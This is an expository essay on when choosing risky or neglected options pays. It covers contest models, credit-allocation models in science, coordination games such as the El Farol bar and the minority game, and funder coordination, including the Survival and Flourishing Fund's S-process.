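In equilibrium, the scientists spread over a range of risks. If everyone chose projects with an 80% chance of success, one of them could switch to a 79% project, barely raising the risk of failure, and outrank every rival if it succeeded. But if everyone else takes huge risks, a safe project may win because the others fail. Gross and Bergstrom don't assume that scientists choose projects at random, since small private differences in taste would produce the same spread.

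With two scientists and one prize, the equations can be solved by hand. Each scientist chooses a project with a success probability between 41% and 100%, and half the time that probability is below 54%. Each wins the prize 41% of the time, and 17% of the time both projects fail and nobody wins. If both had chosen projects certain to succeed, they would have drawn lots for the prize and each would have won half the time, so competition makes both worse off.

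The range of success probabilities that scientists choose narrows as the field grows. A cautious scientist has a decent chance of winning a prize in a small field because enough rivals may fail, but in a large field luck averages out, and enough risky projects nearly always succeed to claim every prize. In the limit, everyone chooses a success probability equal to the number of prizes per contestant. If there are prizes for 30% of a large field, everyone pursues projects with a 30% chance of success.

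Some scientists can opt out of such a contest. A bigger prize then draws more of them in, and the added competition leads contestants to take greater risks. Suppose an ordinary journal publishes any successful study, and an elite journal has room for a quarter of the field's studies. If publishing in the elite journal is worth twice as much, half the scientists aim for it with projects that succeed half the time, and the rest choose safe projects. If it is worth three times as much, three-quarters aim for it, with projects that succeed one time in three. If it is worth five times as much, all of them aim for it, and only a quarter of all projects succeed.

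This depends on judges being able to tell a great result from a good one. If their rankings of successful projects are mostly random, a more valuable success is hardly more likely to win, and the best choice becomes the project most likely to succeed.

### Effort and risk together

Contestants usually choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) study these choices together in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. They use the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a competition to find the best locomotive for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. The horse-powered *Cycloped* was fairly predictable. *Novelty* was an untried design that could have been exceptionally powerful or failed spectacularly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won.

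In Kim and colleagues' model, each contestant's output is effort plus luck. A contestant can choose any probability distribution for luck that averages zero and never makes output negative. Kim and colleagues ask how an organiser should divide a fixed prize budget among first place, second place and so on.

If contestants can't gamble, whether a single prize produces the most effort depends on the cost of effort. When each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, giving everything to the winner produces the *least* effort. If contestants can gamble, a single prize produces the most effort for a wide range of cost patterns, including this one. Suppose that effort *x* costs *x*². A contestant who wants to produce 10 half the time and 0 the other half could alternate between an effort of 10 and no effort, at an average cost of 50. Working steadily at 5 and taking a fair gamble between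 0 and 10 gives the same results at a cost of 25. Because gambling lowers the average cost of trying for exceptional output, a large first prize is less likely to discourage contestants.

In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming that luck averages zero. Contestants choose a distribution of possible outputs, and better distributions take more effort. For a broad class of cost functions, more unequal prizes make output higher on average and riskier.

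### Where standing out stops paying

Entrants have much less reason to differ from one another when there are few of them, particularly in contests with many parts. In an interview for *How to Win Your March Madness Bracket With Analytics‑Driven Strategies* (Kobland, 2026), the sports analyst Jeremy Losak recommends picking every favourite when there are only five or ten opponents. In a very large pool, he would avoid picking a top seed as champion and look for a strong second or third seed.

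This differs from the one-match example, where two rivals were enough to make the underdog worth picking, because a single match allows only two different entries and anyone who backs the favourite will nearly always have a rival who did the same. Over 63 games, rivals' entries differ by chance, and most of their departures from the favourites lose them points. In the digit-guessing game, the string of all ones beats any one realistic-looking random guess about 97% of the time. An entrant facing a handful of such rivals has no need to gamble, but among thousands of them, somebody will guess luckily enough to beat an entry made up only of favourites.

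Additional prizes also favour caution, since an entrant no longer has to beat everyone. Gross and Bergstrom compare ten postdoctoral researchers competing for three permanent jobs with ten assistant professors competing for nine promotions. The postdocs may choose projects with as little as a 27% chance of success, which the professors would never do. A postdoc and a professor working on the same project may therefore disagree about it even if they agree on its scientific merits. But even with a prize for all but one contestant, more than half choose projects riskier than the proportion of prizes would suggest, because nobody wants to be the one left out.

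The case for standing out is weakest when the goal is total output rather than rank. If the office pool paid a dollar for every correct pick, the favourite would be worth 70 cents on average and the underdog 30 cents, however many people chose either. A company that wants to fix as many security flaws as it can has no reason to prefer a method that is unlikely to work just because its rivals use a reliable one.

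The scientists' contest can raise or lower total output, because their equilibrium depends only on which successes rank higher, not on how much more they are worth. In the large field with prizes for 30%, suppose that a project certain to succeed is worth 1. The scientists make the same choice whether a successful 30% project is worth 5 or 2. If it is worth 5, the average scientist produces 1.5, which is more than playing safe would produce. If it is worth 2, the average falls to 0.6.

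Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that luck averages zero, so it does not lower expected output. Even so, an organiser may prefer to share out the prizes if they dislike unpredictable results or want to identify the most able contestants. On the second point, Kim and colleagues cite work by Dawei Fang and Thomas Noe in which less competitive promotion rules reduce gambling and lead to better selections. More effort is not always better, either. Whitmeyer finds that firms racing to make a discovery work harder than is best for them as a group, because part of what each firm gains by winning is a loss to its rivals.

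In both Kim and colleagues' model and the scientists' contest, the worst possible result is also zero. This is reasonable for a failed experiment or a locomotive that won't start, but it poorly describes an AI system whose failure harms people outside the contest, because contestants collect the prize if their gamble succeeds while others bear part of the harm if it fails.

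## Research credit compared with the value of the research

Scientists work largely for credit, which comes as citations, prizes, promotions and sometimes a law or a disease named after them. People who make the same discovery have to share the credit, so scientists have a reason to avoid crowded topics. Spreading out also benefits everyone else, because most discoveries are needed only once. But researchers chasing credit usually spread out less than would be best for everyone.

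### Two researchers and two projects

Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, built a simple model of this problem. Each project has an importance, which is its value to society if anyone completes it, and a probability that a given researcher who tries it will succeed. Each researcher picks one project. Those who succeed at the same project split an amount of credit equal to its importance. (If each of them is equally likely to finish first, giving all the credit to the first would produce the same average payoffs.)

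Suppose two researchers, who each succeed half the time, can choose between projects worth 10 and 7. If both choose the first project, at least one of them succeeds 75% of the time, so the expected value is 7.5 and each researcher expects 3.75 in credit. Either would expect only 3.5 in credit from moving to the second project, so both stay. But if one moved, the expected total value would rise to 5 + 3.5 = 8.5.

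The table shows what happens as more researchers join the project worth 10.

| Researchers | Total expected value | Expected credit for each | Value added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 2.92 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 2.34 | 0.63 |

Credit follows the average return, while the benefit to society follows the marginal value. The second researcher expects 3.75 but adds only 2.5. The other 1.25 comes from the first researcher, whose expected credit falls from 5 to 3.75. With *k* researchers on a project of importance *w*, each succeeding with probability *p*, the two quantities are

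- credit for each researcher = *w*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) ÷ *k*
- value added by the last researcher = *wp*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1).

Society gains if one researcher leaves the first project for any alternative worth more than 5, but the researcher gains only if the alternative is worth more than 7.5. If it is worth between 5 and 7.5, both researchers stay on the first project for the credit, even though one of them should leave.

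Kleinberg and Oren proved that the best possible assignment of researchers to projects is worth at most twice as much as the one that credit-seeking researchers settle on. With *n* equally able researchers, the ratio can reach 2 − 1/*n*. For example, suppose ten researchers who never fail can choose among one project worth 10 and nine projects worth slightly less than 1 each. A tenth of the credit for the big project is worth more than all the credit for a small one, so all ten choose the big project and produce 10. One researcher on each project would have produced almost 19.

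In other cases the loss is tiny. If ten researchers with a 50% chance of success choose between the original projects worth 10 and 7, six settle on the first and four on the second. Five on each would be best, but only by about 0.4%, because both projects are already very likely to succeed.

### Overpaying some projects or some people

A research community could fix the two-person example by giving the second project more credit than it is worth. If the project is worth 7 and earns 8 units of credit, a researcher working on it alone would expect 4, more than the 3.75 from sharing the first project, so the two would choose different projects. But if the credit rose above about 13.3, both would choose the second project and produce only 5.25, less than the 7.5 they produced without any correction.

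Hard projects may need extra credit most. For example, an easy project might be worth 10 and doable by anyone, while a hard one is worth 40 but each researcher has only a 10% chance of completing it. Two researchers on the easy project get 5 each, so neither would leave for an expected 4. But the second researcher adds nothing to the easy project and would add an expected 4 on the hard one. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) describes Kleinberg and Oren's main finding as showing that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved.

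The other remedy is to give some researchers more than their share of the credit. Famous scientists tend to get more credit than others for similar work, which sociologists call the "Matthew effect". In the original example, if a senior researcher took all the credit whenever both succeeded, the junior one would get credit for the first project only when the senior one failed. The junior researcher's expected credit would then be 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which equals the value that a second researcher adds. The junior researcher would prefer the second project, which offers 3.5, and the total expected value would rise to 8.5. The arrangement is unfair, but it makes the junior researcher's incentive match the public's.

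These corrections require someone to know how much credit to move, and even perfect knowledge may not be enough. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) note in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* that Kleinberg and Oren also found broad classes of cases in which no adjustment of credit leads to the best outcome.

### The fear of being scooped

In a student report, *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) proposed a correction that needs no central planner. Researchers hate it when someone else solves their problem, partly because they lose the work they have done. The report adds a "scoop penalty" to Kleinberg and Oren's model, so that you lose a fixed fraction of your chosen project's importance whenever another researcher succeeds at it.

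In the two-person example, a fraction just over 5% is enough to make the second project the better choice. A researcher on the shared project then loses a little more than 0.5 in the half of cases where the other researcher succeeds, which lowers the expected payoff from 3.75 to just below 3.5.

Carmon and colleagues proved that, with equally able researchers and a suitable penalty, the best assignment of researchers to projects is worth less than 1.5 times as much as any equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Without the penalty, the ratio can approach 2. They could not prove that the penalty helps when researchers differ in ability. In their simulations of 250 randomly generated cases with 50 researchers and 100 projects, it improved the results by roughly 10%, both for identical researchers and for varied ones.

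The penalty for being scooped matters more if researchers don't split credit. Carmon and colleagues point out that when two groups publish very similar results within a short time, each usually gets more than half the credit it would have got alone, and later papers tend to cite both. If every successful researcher got full credit, nobody would have a reason to avoid crowded projects. Among projects certain to succeed, everyone would choose the most important one, even if it was only slightly more important than the rest. If simultaneous discoverers each got 90% of the full credit, a project only a little more than 11% better than the others could still attract the whole field. Scientists don't crowd together like this, so something must be deterring them, plausibly the fear of being scooped.

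### How the priority rule spreads scientists out

Credit-seeking scientists do badly compared with a perfect planner. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) compares them instead with scientists who care only about the truth, and they do much better. In its example, a community of chemists wants to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more promising than building models by guesswork, so every chemist who cares only about the truth uses crystallography. If only guesswork can succeed, they never find the structure.

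Now suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A chemist's chance of winning is their method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Some chemists switch to the less promising method because fewer people use it.

Kitcher first considers methods for which *n* workers have a *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) chance of finding the answer. Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. He assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both succeed. If *k* is large, *N* prize-seekers settle near

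*n** = *p*₁*N* ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

on the first method. The best number for the community is

*n* = *N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*.

With 30 chemists, *k* = 0.5 and limits of 60% and 30%, the prize-seekers split 20 to 10, in proportion to each method's promise, as bettors do in an efficient pari-mutuel pool. The best split is 16 to 14, because far fewer than 20 people can bring either method close to its limit. Still, the prize-seekers have an 89.8% chance of finding the structure, less than 0.2 percentage points below the best possible. If they all used the more promising method, their chance would be 60%.

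In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) sought to explain why science rewards only the first discoverer, however close the others were. He argued that this "priority rule" allocates effort efficiently when a second success would add little. For example, two programmes might be developing the same vaccine, with independent chances of success of 60% and 30%. If every success earned a full prize, their expected prizes would be 0.60 and 0.30. If only the first success earned a prize, and each programme was equally likely to come first when both succeeded, their expected prizes would be 0.51 and 0.21. The ratio between them rises from 2 to about 2.4, so more scientists join the stronger programme. The weaker programme still attracts some, because its smaller reward is shared among fewer people.

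### Objections to the credit models

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, disputes the assumption that a second discovery adds nothing. A published result may be wrong, and repeating the experiment is a particularly convincing way to check it. In one large project, only about 39% of the published psychology findings retested held up. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers, and other researchers had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that succeeded. Under the priority rule, researchers get a lot of credit for making a new claim and almost none for testing one. They can therefore neglect replication for years without it becoming more attractive to them, even though it may be very valuable to everyone else. The same could be true of checking another laboratory's evaluation of an AI system.

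The priority rule also depends on people knowing who was first. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, by Rubin and Schneider, argues that scientists usually credit whoever they hear about first. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, but Schelling later wrote a book that reached a much wider audience. Rubin and Schneider use a model of social networks to show that well-connected groups can get more than their share of credit even if they are no more skilled and nobody is biased against others. If scientists choose projects partly by their own chance of being noticed, the rule may no longer distribute them efficiently across projects.

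Bergstrom and colleagues object that Kleinberg and Oren left out time. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model, scientists decide whether to leave their everyday work and race to solve a major problem. In one example, three linguists could try to decode an ancient inscription. Alice has a research capacity of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. Joining subtracts 4 from an entrant's payoff, and each entrant expects a share of 15 in proportion to capacity. The 15 is the prize minus the value of the work they put aside.

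Alice alone would expect 15 − 4 = 11. If Bob joins, she expects 6 and he expects 1, so he gains by entering even though their combined total falls by 4. Together they solve the problem, on average, in two-thirds of the time Alice would take alone. Bob's entry is worthwhile overall only if other people value that speed at more than 4. Carol would lose about 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out, however urgent the problem is for everyone else. A race can therefore attract too many scientists or too few.

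Sharing partial results can make this worse. Bergstrom and colleagues show that some scientists may take credit for the easy stages and then drop out, even though they would have stayed to the end if credit came only from a full solution. Publishing early helps those who remain, but the field may still solve the problem more slowly.

Researchers also disagree about whether ambition produces enough unusual research. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, models scientists who trade off a project's impact, its chance of success and how quickly they can finish it. In his model, credit-seekers do not form especially effective communities. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that scientists trained in one method can't easily move to another. Universities and funders therefore shape how research effort is distributed, through the people they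 train and recruit, long before anyone compares the odds of success.

### When credit and value agree

Under one pattern of returns, a researcher seeking a share of credit and a funder seeking the most good should avoid the crowd to the same degree. Let *X*ᵢ be the effort already going into area *i*, and suppose the area produces a total value of *V*ᵢ ln *X*ᵢ. Differentiating gives

marginal value = *V*ᵢ ÷ *X*ᵢ.

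This has the same form as the return on a small pari-mutuel stake, with *V*ᵢ in place of the probability of winning. If each area offered a fixed pool of credit proportional to *V*ᵢ, and researchers shared it in proportion to their effort, the credit for a little extra work would be proportional to the value of that work. The pool must be fixed, because researchers who split credit for everything the area had ever produced would again be following the average return. The best allocation makes *V*ᵢ ÷ *X*ᵢ equal everywhere, so each area should get effort in proportion to *V*ᵢ.

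Suppose three areas have the numbers from the racing pool, with *V* values of 60, 30 and 10 and existing efforts of 75, 20 and 5. A little extra effort in each area is then worth exactly what a small bet on the corresponding option returned.

However, larger contributors should behave differently from bettors. A funder with 5 units should put 2.5 into each of the two smaller areas, whereas the bettor put only 1.7 on the long shot to protect the payout on their own stake. With 25 units, the funder would add to the two smaller areas until effort across all three was in the right proportions, 60:30:10, while the bettor stopped well short of that.

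The real returns to research may be roughly logarithmic in a field with many different problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more or less valuable on average, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that each take 1 unit of effort, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first group takes 10 units in total, the second 100 and the third 1,000. Each later group produces the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the effort, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort.

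The result doesn't depend much on the order in which researchers tackle the problems. Cotton-Barratt finds a similar pattern if they start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. If they work on everything at once, returns fall more slowly. In one of his examples, an area has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduces the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

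In a companion post, *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt compares the prediction with data on drug approvals, production costs, quality of life and the history of research, and finds support for it. He calls it a "law" only in the sense that Moore's law is one. The philosopher Patrick Suppes also used logarithmic returns in *Rational allocation of resources to scientific research*, describing them as idealised "but not wholly unrealistic".

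### When neglect is a poor guide

Logarithmic returns would justify using neglectedness as a proxy for marginal value, since halving the existing effort would double the value of adding more. But the formula fails in an empty field. As existing effort, *X*ᵢ, approaches zero, marginal value, *V*ᵢ ÷ *X*ᵢ, grows without limit, so the first dollar would be worth more than any amount spent elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

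Even in an established field, the number of people on a project can be a poor guide to whether it needs more. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, if every researcher is sure to succeed at a project, a second one adds nothing. If each researcher has only a 1% chance of success, the tenth still adds 91% as much as the first. An extra researcher would therefore help the harder project more, even if ten people are already on it and only one is on the easier project.

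Some work is nearly useless until enough people are doing it. Kitcher's second kind of method starts slowly, speeds up once it has a critical mass of workers, and levels off as it becomes crowded. If 20 workers are enough to realise all of its potential, then by his formula, the first worker adds less than 1% of that potential and the tenth adds about 7.5%, or about ten times as much. With logarithmic returns, the first unit of effort would instead be about ten times as valuable as the tenth.

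In that situation, a community can get stuck on one method. Suppose 100 chemists all use a method with a 60% chance of success, while a neglected alternative needs 20 people to reach its full 30% chance. Each chemist has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. One who switched alone would have about a 0.2% chance, so nobody switches. If ten switched together, they would each have a 1.5% chance, and the community's chance of finding the answer would rise from 60% to 75%. Others would then follow until about a third of the chemists were using the second method, which would bring the community's chance to 90%.

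Kitcher would solve this with laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once. A funder can do the same by paying for ten positions together. If it funded a single position first, it would probably see no result and might conclude that the other chemists were right to stay away.

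## What happens when everyone looks for the neglected option

Choosing a neglected option works for one person if everyone else keeps their current choices. If everyone follows the same advice, they may all choose the same option, which would then no longer be neglected.

Suppose two areas of safety research are equally valuable and have logarithmic returns, so that doubling the effort in either adds the same benefit. The first has 60 units of effort and the second has 40. Ten funders with 10 units each decide separately which area to support. An extra unit is worth 1/60 in the first area and 1/40 in the second, so all ten choose the second. The totals become 60 and 140, and an extra unit is now worth more than twice as much in the first area as in the second.

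| Funders choosing the second area | Total in first area | Total in second area | Added benefit, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 140 | 88% |
| 8 | 80 | 120 | 97% |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 120 | 80 | 97% |
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 69% |

The loss from crowding is only 12% here because logarithmic returns fall slowly. If the second area had needed just one grant of 10 units, nine of the ten funders would have wasted their money.

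The funders can also repeat this mistake every year. Suppose the ten give the same amount each year, other donors keep supplying 60 and 40, and each of the ten chooses an area based on the previous year's totals. In the second year they all switch to the first area, and in the third they all switch back. They average 78% of the best possible benefit, although each can show every year that it chose the area with less money in those totals.

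Thinking one step further doesn't help if everyone does it. A funder who expects the other nine to choose the second area predicts totals of 60 and 130, so chooses the first. If all ten reason this way, the totals are 160 and 40, the worst result in the table. The funders have the same information and draw the same conclusion, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Funders who can divide their money can easily avoid this problem. If each gives 4 units to the first area and 6 to the second, both areas end up with 100 units. But they need to know roughly how much the others will give, and a researcher can't easily divide a career.

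### Choosing at random

There are 210 ways to choose which six funders support the second area. Each is a Nash equilibrium, because no funder could improve the result by moving alone. But a funder cannot tell from the example whether to be one of the six.

One solution is a mixed strategy, in which each funder chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If each of ten funders independently has a 60% chance of picking the second area, exactly six will pick it only a quarter of the time, but five, six or seven will pick it two-thirds of the time. The average benefit is about 98% of the best possible, which is better than if all ten did the same analysis and picked the same area.

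Randomising works less well when there are only a few large funders. If two funders each had to put 50 units into a single area, they would average 91% by choosing at random with the best possible probabilities. That is only slightly better than the 88% they would get if both chose the second area.

It also isn't obvious that real people would find the right probabilities for a mixed strategy. In equilibrium, the options a player randomises over must be equally good on average, or the player would drop the worse ones. So no player has a positive reason to use exactly the equilibrium probabilities.

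### The bar problem and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur explored how people might spread out without randomising. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), he imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to go to a bar modelled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come, and each person knows only how many came in past weeks.

No forecast can be right if everyone shares it, because they will all go to the bar if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. For example, suppose everyone expects each week's attendance to match the previous week's, and 35 people came last week. All 100 go this week. Next week they expect 100, so nobody goes, and attendance keeps alternating between 100 and 0.

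In Arthur's computer experiments, each person had a random set of rules for predicting attendance and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another a continuation of the recent trend. Average attendance always settled at 60. Individuals kept changing rules, but at any time about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. If too many rules predicted more than 60, attendance fell, which made the rules predicting fewer look more accurate and brought people back.

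This result depends on having enough variety among the rules. Arthur notes that if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would always turn up. Even when attendance averages 60, there can be a lot of waste, since attendance that alternated between 20 and 100 would have the same average.

The minority game makes that waste easier to measure. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang had an odd number of players choose between two sides and gave a point to everyone on the less popular one. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win. If 1,000 choose the same side, only one player wins, so large swings waste points. If everyone tossed a fair coin, about 488 would win on average.

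Challet and Zhang's players see only which side won in the last few rounds. Each player has several strategies and follows the one that would have scored best so far. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history. The swings became smaller when players could remember more rounds. Players tended to do worse when they had more strategies, partly because they kept switching to ones that had just been lucky.

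In one experiment, the worst player was repeatedly replaced by a copy of the best. The population improved when copying sometimes introduced a new strategy, but when the copies were perfect, every player eventually had the same strategy and the waste was enormous. That strategy had beaten a varied population but did badly once everyone used it. Similarly, a funder's method for finding neglected areas may have a good record only because few other funders use it.

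Studying past results more closely may not help either. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* describes a "maladaptive" phase of the game, in which no information available to the players' strategies could help predict the next minority.

### What people do in experiments

People often coordinate better than these examples suggest. In a market-entry game, players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with a known capacity, and entrants lose out if too many enter. Daniel Kahneman reported in 1988 that the number of entrants came so close to capacity, even though the players could not communicate, that it looked like magic to a psychologist.

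James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale (1995) ran a version with 20 players. Anyone who stayed out earned 1 unit. If *m* players entered a market with capacity *c*, each entrant earned

1 + 2(*c* − *m*).

Entering and staying out are therefore equally good when *m* equals *c*. If each of *n* players enters with probability *p*, an entrant expects (*n* − 1)*p* others to enter too. Setting 1 + (*n* − 1)*p* equal to *c* gives the mixed equilibrium

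*p* = (*c* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1).

In theory, with 20 players and a capacity of 11, each should enter about 53% of the time. The number of entrants followed the capacity closely as it changed from round to round. As in Arthur's bar, the group came close to equilibrium even though its individual members did not. They behaved very differently from one another, and few seemed to randomise as the theory predicts.

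In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found a large exception when success depended on skill. Each player had a rank, and the highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of 4, nine entrants would break even as a group, because four would share $50 and the other five would lose $10 each. With eleven entrants, the group would lose $20.

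Chance decided the ranks in some rounds, and a skill test that players took afterwards decided them in others. More players entered when skill counted. Most entrants in those rounds expected to make a profit themselves, even though they expected entrants as a group to lose money.

The excess was greatest when recruiters had told volunteers that skill at trivia would affect their earnings. This attracted people who were good at trivia, but they didn't consider that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect". A researcher who moves into an overlooked field because of unusual training may make the same mistake, since others who notice the field will often have similar training.

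Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation, because people may also like taking chances on their own competence. The effect also depends on the task, because people tend to overrate themselves relative to others at easy tasks and underrate themselves at hard ones. Don Moore and Daylian Cain (2007), among others, found that too many people entered markets with easy tasks, at the expense of markets with hard tasks. Hard problems may therefore stay neglected partly because each potential entrant assumes others would be better at them.

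A Swedish lottery tested the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale, with tens of thousands of entries a day. Players chose positive whole numbers, and the lowest number that only one person had chosen won. With three players and only the numbers 1 and 2, this is a minority game, because whoever chooses differently from the other two wins. Each player should choose between the numbers at random with equal probability, so a quarter of the time all three choose the same number and nobody wins. With more players and numbers, the equilibrium is still a mixed strategy, with a particular probability for each number (Srinivasan and Simon, 2024).

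*Testing Game Theory in the Field* (Östling, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared this equilibrium with results from the lottery and from a smaller laboratory version. An earlier paper by Wang and Östling, *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, reports that players at first chose very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round numbers, but then moved surprisingly close to the equilibrium in both settings.

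Some of the remaining errors fit a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think and assume that others think fewer. These differences would help spread out the ten funders in the example, since one-step thinkers would choose the second area and two-step thinkers would choose the first.

People may find it harder to learn the equilibrium in larger groups. *Rational and actual behavior in lowest unique bid auctions* (Pigolotti, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2011) studied internet auctions in which the lowest unique bid wins. Bids matched the equilibrium very closely in auctions with few bidders and less closely in those with many. Lottery players and experimental subjects also get quick, repeated results, while a funder may wait years to learn whether a field was too crowded. It would therefore be unwise to rely on funders converging in the same way.

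### Rivals and partners

Rivals often have good reason to keep their choices secret. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest between scientists, anyone who knew a rival's choice could pick a slightly riskier project to outrank it. A bettor who reveals a neglected long shot may attract other bets and lose the advantage. Randomising protects both the scientist and the bettor because opponents can't predict their choices.

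When people share a goal, unpredictability only makes it harder for them to coordinate. If one of the ten funders always supports the second area and everyone knows it, the other nine can plan around that choice. The group can then decide who funds which area instead of relying on luck to produce the right split.

The simplest way to do this is for the ten funders to tell one another their plans before committing any money. If all ten announce the second area, they still need a rule for deciding who will switch, but almost any rule will do. For example, the first four in alphabetical order could switch to the first area.

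Coordinating through announcements requires people to be honest about their plans and mostly keep to them, and partial disagreement can undermine both. Suppose two funders want the same project to go ahead, but one of them also has a favourite of its own. That funder can announce that it will spend everything on its favourite, hoping the other will pay for the shared project. If both try this, nobody may pay, as in the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer would be enough but everyone waits for someone else. An honest announcement can also do harm if others stay away because of it and the plan then falls through.

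Funders can instead decide in sequence. If each sees the current totals and gives to the smaller area, the first two choose the second area and raise it to 60, level with the first. The other eight then alternate between the two, and both areas finish at 100. The funders don't have to agree on a plan or predict each other's choices.

Giving in sequence helps only if the totals are up to date. If every grant takes a year to become public, all ten funders still see 60 and 40, and the sequence makes no difference. But even one update helps a great deal. If five funders give first, making the totals 60 and 90, and the other five see those figures before giving, the final totals are 110 and 90, which produce more than 99% of the best possible benefit.

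Having funders choose in turn can also stall if everyone waits to see what the others do. It suits strategic substitutes much better than complements, since nobody gains by being first into an area that needs a critical mass. Funders who treat earlier grants as evidence of quality may follow the first few funders into an area that should have received less money.

Finally, they can pool their money, so that one decision-maker gives 40 units to the first area and 60 to the second. A pool can also supply a critical mass at once. But its members must agree on what they value and trust whoever decides. The pool replaces ten separate judgements with one, so a bad assumption affects all the money.

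### A simulated sequence

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mostly to organisations working on AI risk, tries to combine shared information with independent judgement. In its "S-process", groups of evaluators called recommenders work with a simulation of how they would spend the money. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

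Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each organisation, depending on how much it has already received. The recommenders then discuss and revise their estimates. The funder similarly estimates the value of letting each recommender direct more money. In a 2021 round, the software then simulated the recommenders taking turns, each giving $1,000 to the organisation where it would do the most good by that recommender's estimates, until the money ran out. This is much like the ten funders deciding in sequence, except that it happens before anyone pays out the main grants and there is no delay between choices.

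The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders and one funder, Tallinn. Six recommenders worked in the main track, three in a fairness track, and three in a freedom track. They recommended $34.33 million in total, although the fund had expected $10–20 million.

An organisation can get a lot of money without wide support. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, the main track recommended $46,000, the fairness track nothing and the freedom track $1.56 million. A simulated recommender in the same round, which used the average of everyone's estimates, gave the institute nothing but gave the research organisation FAR AI $676,000, nearly three-quarters of its total. Letting individuals direct money protects unpopular options, but one person's excessive enthusiasm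 can then be enough to fund a poor one.

The estimates depend partly on what applicants say they could spend. In the 2021 version, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line by default, reaching zero at the most the organisation could use. If an organisation could use $200,000, another dollar would be worth half as much as the first once it had $100,000. If it claimed it could use $400,000, it would reach that point only at $200,000. A recommender who stopped funding it there would give it twice as much, so applicants had a reason to ask for more. A steadily falling line also can't represent a project that is useless until it has enough money to start.

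Recommenders who know the same people and use the same ideas may overlook the same things. In 2021, most of the money went to organisations openly associated with effective altruism. Tallinn chose recommenders partly for their different perspectives and partly at random, which should reduce the problem. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, aimed at work that its earlier rounds may not have supported. Each round has its own recommenders and an expected $2–4 million. However, a field that one funder has neglected may not need that funder's help. Climate change, for example, receives plenty of money elsewhere.

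The process also has to account for money awarded outside it. Applicants can receive "speculation grants" while they wait for the main decision, and in 2025 these exceeded the final recommendations by $0.59 million. The Secure AI Project, for example, had already been awarded $520,000 when it was recommended for $383,000. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had to adjust its totals because another grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, had recommended money that speculation grants already covered.

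Donors outside the process may give less to an organisation if they expect Tallinn to fill the gap. The fund's matching pledges change that incentive by making some of his money depend on theirs. With one-to-one matching, an outside donor who gives $100,000 brings the organisation $200,000, as long as the match is within the pledge's limit. But an organisation that fails to attract outside donors gets less, and the pledge may draw donations away from other organisations that needed them more.

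Pooling creates a different risk for applicants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the consortium chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them $5.44 million. Separate funders might have duplicated one another's grants, but an applicant misjudged by one could still have applied to another.

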